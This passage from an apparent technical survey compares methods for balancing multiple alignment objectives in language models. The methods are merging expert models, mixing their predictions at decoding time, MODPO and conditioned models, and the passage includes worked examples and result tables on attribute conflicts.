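Merging also makes it easy to add an attribute. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang and colleagues added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, to their six preferences, raising the number of combinations from 8 to 16. For merging, they trained two new experts and kept the old ones. They retrained the prompted reinforcement learning model on all 16 combinations, and GPT-4 still preferred the merged models in 59% of comparisons, excluding ties. Jang and colleagues argue that the training the prompted model needs grows exponentially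 with the number of preferences. This is true if it has to be trained on every combination, but MOC and MAESTRO handled preference weights that were not used in their training.

### Experts trained on mixtures

An expert that learns from only one reward may give up more of the others than any user would want. *Bone Soups* illustrates the problem with a model that has just two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and these rewards:

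$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2.$$

The best model for $r_1$ is at (1, 1) and the best for $r_2$ is at (3, −1). Averaging their parameters gives (2, 0), where the average reward is −3.5. The best point for equal weights on the two rewards is (2, −0.6), where the average reward is −2.6. The two points differ because $r_2$ falls four times as fast as $r_1$ as $y$ moves away from its best value, but merging gives both models' values of $y$ equal weight.

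The remedy is to train each expert on a mixture of the rewards, here 60% of one and 40% of the other. Averaging these two experts gives about (2, −0.58), which is almost as good as the best point. The user's weights must then be converted into weights on the experts. If the experts trained on 70/30 and 30/70 mixtures, a user who wants 60/40 gets 75% of one expert and 25% of the other. A request for 90/10 lies outside the experts' range and gives coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5, so the merged model has to extrapolate. The developers also have to choose the mixture. They try three candidates for a fifth of the training, which can add roughly half to the compute needed to train the experts.

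On Llama 2 7B, *Bone Soups* compares this method with Rewarded Soups and with the conditioned model from Rewards-in-Context. The comparison also includes multi-objective decoding, described below. These are the hypervolumes, where higher is better, and the lowest controllability score on any of the three tasks:

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Summaries | Lowest controllability |
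|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Soups | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Rewarded Soups | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.45 | 0.66 | 1.23 | 0.80 |

The conditioned model did much worse on dialogue but had the largest hypervolume on summaries, although only six of its eleven settings there lay on its own front. These results don't show that merging is generally better than conditioning, because Rewards-in-Context uses supervised training and the experts used reinforcement learning. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, MAESTRO, a conditioned model trained by reinforcement learning, beat Bone Soups on dialogue and nearly tied with it on summaries.

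### Mixing the predictions

Instead of merging the experts, a developer can run them all and combine their predictions. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derive a rule for this from the optimum of preference training. Each expert is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r_i/\beta)$. Raising each expert's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

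$$\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

because the weights sum to one. The right side is the best model for the weighted reward, so perfect experts would need no further training. This is exact for whole answers. Multi-objective decoding applies the rule token by token and always takes the token with the highest product, which is an approximation.

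Suppose the helpful expert gives "Spray" a probability of 0.8 and "Call" 0.2, while the harmless expert gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The choice changes from "Call" to "Spray" when the weight on helpfulness passes 0.61. If the harmless expert gave "Spray" only 0.001 and "Call" 0.999, the weight would have to pass 0.83. An expert that gives a word a very low probability can therefore block it even when that expert's weight is fairly low.

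With three attributes weighted equally, this method's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of merged parameters. Shi and colleagues also prove that with the usual KL penalty, the best model for a set of weights may not lie between the experts' parameters. In their experiments, separately trained models still balanced harmlessness and humor better, and MODPO was slightly better on a safety task.

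The experts need the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, but they can have different sizes. Shi and colleagues combined two models with 13 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Running three experts takes more computation and memory than running one, since each makes a prediction for every token and all have to be in memory. Rame and colleagues got better results in an image-captioning task by averaging predictions than by merging parameters, but averaging took twice the computation.

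Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, leave the language model unchanged and train a separate scorer for each reward. The scorer estimates from an unfinished answer how high the finished one will score, and this estimate is used to raise or lower the probability of each possible next token. Users can combine scorers with any weights, and the scorers worked with a language model they had not been trained for. In the experiments, however, each scorer was built from a model as large as the one it steered.

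The main requirements of these methods are:

| Method | Models to train | Models running per answer | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | One per preference vector | One | The weighted sum describes what users want |
| Rewarded Soups | One per attribute | One, after merging | Averages of the experts' parameters work well |
| Bone Soups | One per attribute, plus trial runs | One, after merging | The same, for experts trained on mixtures |
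| Multi-objective decoding | One per attribute | All experts | The token-by-token rule is close to the best whole answer |
| Conditioned model | One | One | The model learns to follow its settings |

Storing several models is seldom a problem if developers train only low-rank adapters, since each additional expert or MODPO model then takes a small fraction of a full model's space. Merging for each user is harder, because a server has to load or mix different parameters whenever the preference weights change. A conditioned model uses the same parameters for everyone, so it can answer users with different settings in one batch.

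### Which attributes need a choice

Training or merging several models is unnecessary if one model can satisfy everyone. Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether developers can tell this in advance. They paired helpfulness with seven other attributes, four scored by people in HelpSteer and three scored by GPT-4 in UltraFeedback. They trained some MODPO models to increase verbosity and others to reduce it; switching between the two only requires changing the sign of the margin.

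Before the MODPO training, they measured the conflict rate, which is how often the two attributes favour different answers, and the correlation between the attributes. For the correlation, they had the SFT model answer 400 prompts, scored the answers on both attributes with a reward model, and checked whether high scores on one went with high scores on the other. A low conflict rate and a high correlation should mean that training can improve both attributes together.

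| Paired with helpfulness | Scored by | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 2.7% | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence | People | 6.7% | 0.91 | All |
| Complexity | People | 20.2% | 0.10 | Two of five |
| More verbosity | People | 22.6% | −0.16 | Only 0.9 |
| Concision | People | 77.4% | 0.16 | None |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 16.4% | 0.88 | None |
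| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18.1% | 0.85 | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19.2% | 0.81 | None |

On the human-scored data, the measurements predicted the results well. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706. Concision, whose conflict rate is that of verbosity subtracted from 100%, produced a clear trade-off:

| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Words |
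|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.621 | 0.420 | 202 |
| 0.1 | 0.573 | 0.282 | 41 |
| 0.4 | 0.628 | 0.343 | 84 |
| 0.8 | 0.696 | 0.520 | 217 |

Even with a conflict rate of 77.4%, the model at 0.4 wrote much shorter answers than the SFT model without becoming less helpful. Tsoi and Dönmez apparently don't count such a small gain in helpfulness as an improvement. A high conflict rate therefore means that users who want more helpfulness from the trained model have to accept longer answers, even though a concise model may be no worse than the SFT model.

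### Long and repetitive answers

On the GPT-4-scored data, the measurements suggested that both attributes would improve, but the second got worse at every weight. Truthfulness, for example, fell from 0.602 to between 0.419 and 0.507. These models also became extremely wordy. Some averaged about 970 words, compared with 234 for the SFT model, and over 95% of their answers repeated a sequence of four words or tokens.

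Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers with a repetition penalty and a ban on repeated four-token sequences. This roughly halved answer lengths for both datasets. The HelpSteer scores barely changed, while the UltraFeedback scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following were now all higher than for an SFT model under the same restrictions, at every weight tested. Truthfulness was 0.543 to 0.574, still below the SFT model's 0.595.

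Much of the apparent conflict therefore came from how the models generated text, and a developer who saw only the original scores might have offered users a choice they didn't need. The cause is less certain, because the new answers differed in wording and content as well as length. The same reward model also scored both versions, and it may simply give repetitive text lower scores. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's scores follow length more closely than human scores do. But the experiments on the two datasets also used different base models and amounts of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human scoring.

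The conflict rate isn't enough by itself, either. Training the second reward model only on conflicting pairs for instruction-following moved the results towards a trade-off, but they didn't quite reach one.

### Reaching the weights in between

Tsoi and Dönmez also tested whether a few MODPO models can replace models trained at the weights between them. They trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness at six weights from 0 to 1. At each of the five midpoints between adjacent weights, they compared a model trained directly at that weight with the nearest of the six models and with a model made by averaging the parameters of the two neighbours. They repeated the nearest-model test with only three trained models, at 0, 0.5 and 1.

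These are the average differences from direct training, excluding the target of 0.5 because the set of three already contained the right model. Across the six trained models, helpfulness varied by 10.7 points and harmlessness by 15.6.

| Substitute | Difference in helpfulness | Difference in harmlessness | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 | 1.69 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 | 2.40 |
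| Merging two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.14 |

Merging came closest to direct training overall, though not at every target. The difference from direct training was too small to detect in five of ten comparisons for merging and two of ten for the nearest of six models. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that neither substitute reliably matches direct training, and they advise training directly when the exact behaviour matters.

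The scores also raise doubts about using direct training as the standard for judging merged models. The model trained at a weight of 0.7 was less helpful and less harmless than the one trained at 0.6, and the model trained at 0.9 was worse on both attributes than the one trained at 0.8. Each weight had only one training run, so chance differences between runs may be as large as the errors from merging. A developer who trains directly at a new weight should still compare the result with models at nearby weights.

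### Choosing between one model and several

A fixed preference is enough for correctness and helpfulness. Users don't have to give up one to get the other, so a setting would only let them choose a worse answer. The 60/40 split among users is a problem only when the attributes they want conflict. Developers can check for this with little effort by measuring the conflict rate and the correlation, provided they also look at how long and repetitive the answers are.

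A few separate models suffice when developers know in advance which compromises people want. Microsoft's Bing chat, for example, offered three modes, "More Creative", "More Balanced" and "More Precise". Three MODPO models could provide these modes, and the developers could test each one thoroughly before release. Fixed models also prevent users from turning harmlessness down by writing a different setting into the prompt, as long as those users can't access the more permissive model.

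Merging extends this approach to many weightings of a few attributes, and it suits developers who already have the expert models or expect to add attributes later. A single conditioned model makes the most sense when many users want different compromises, or when one person wants a short answer now and a detailed one a minute later, because it needs no parameter changes between requests. Training it can also take less compute, as MAESTRO used about half the GPU hours of Rewarded Soups. But if its answers hardly change with the setting, as happened with several prompt-based models, a developer would do better with two or three models that behave differently.
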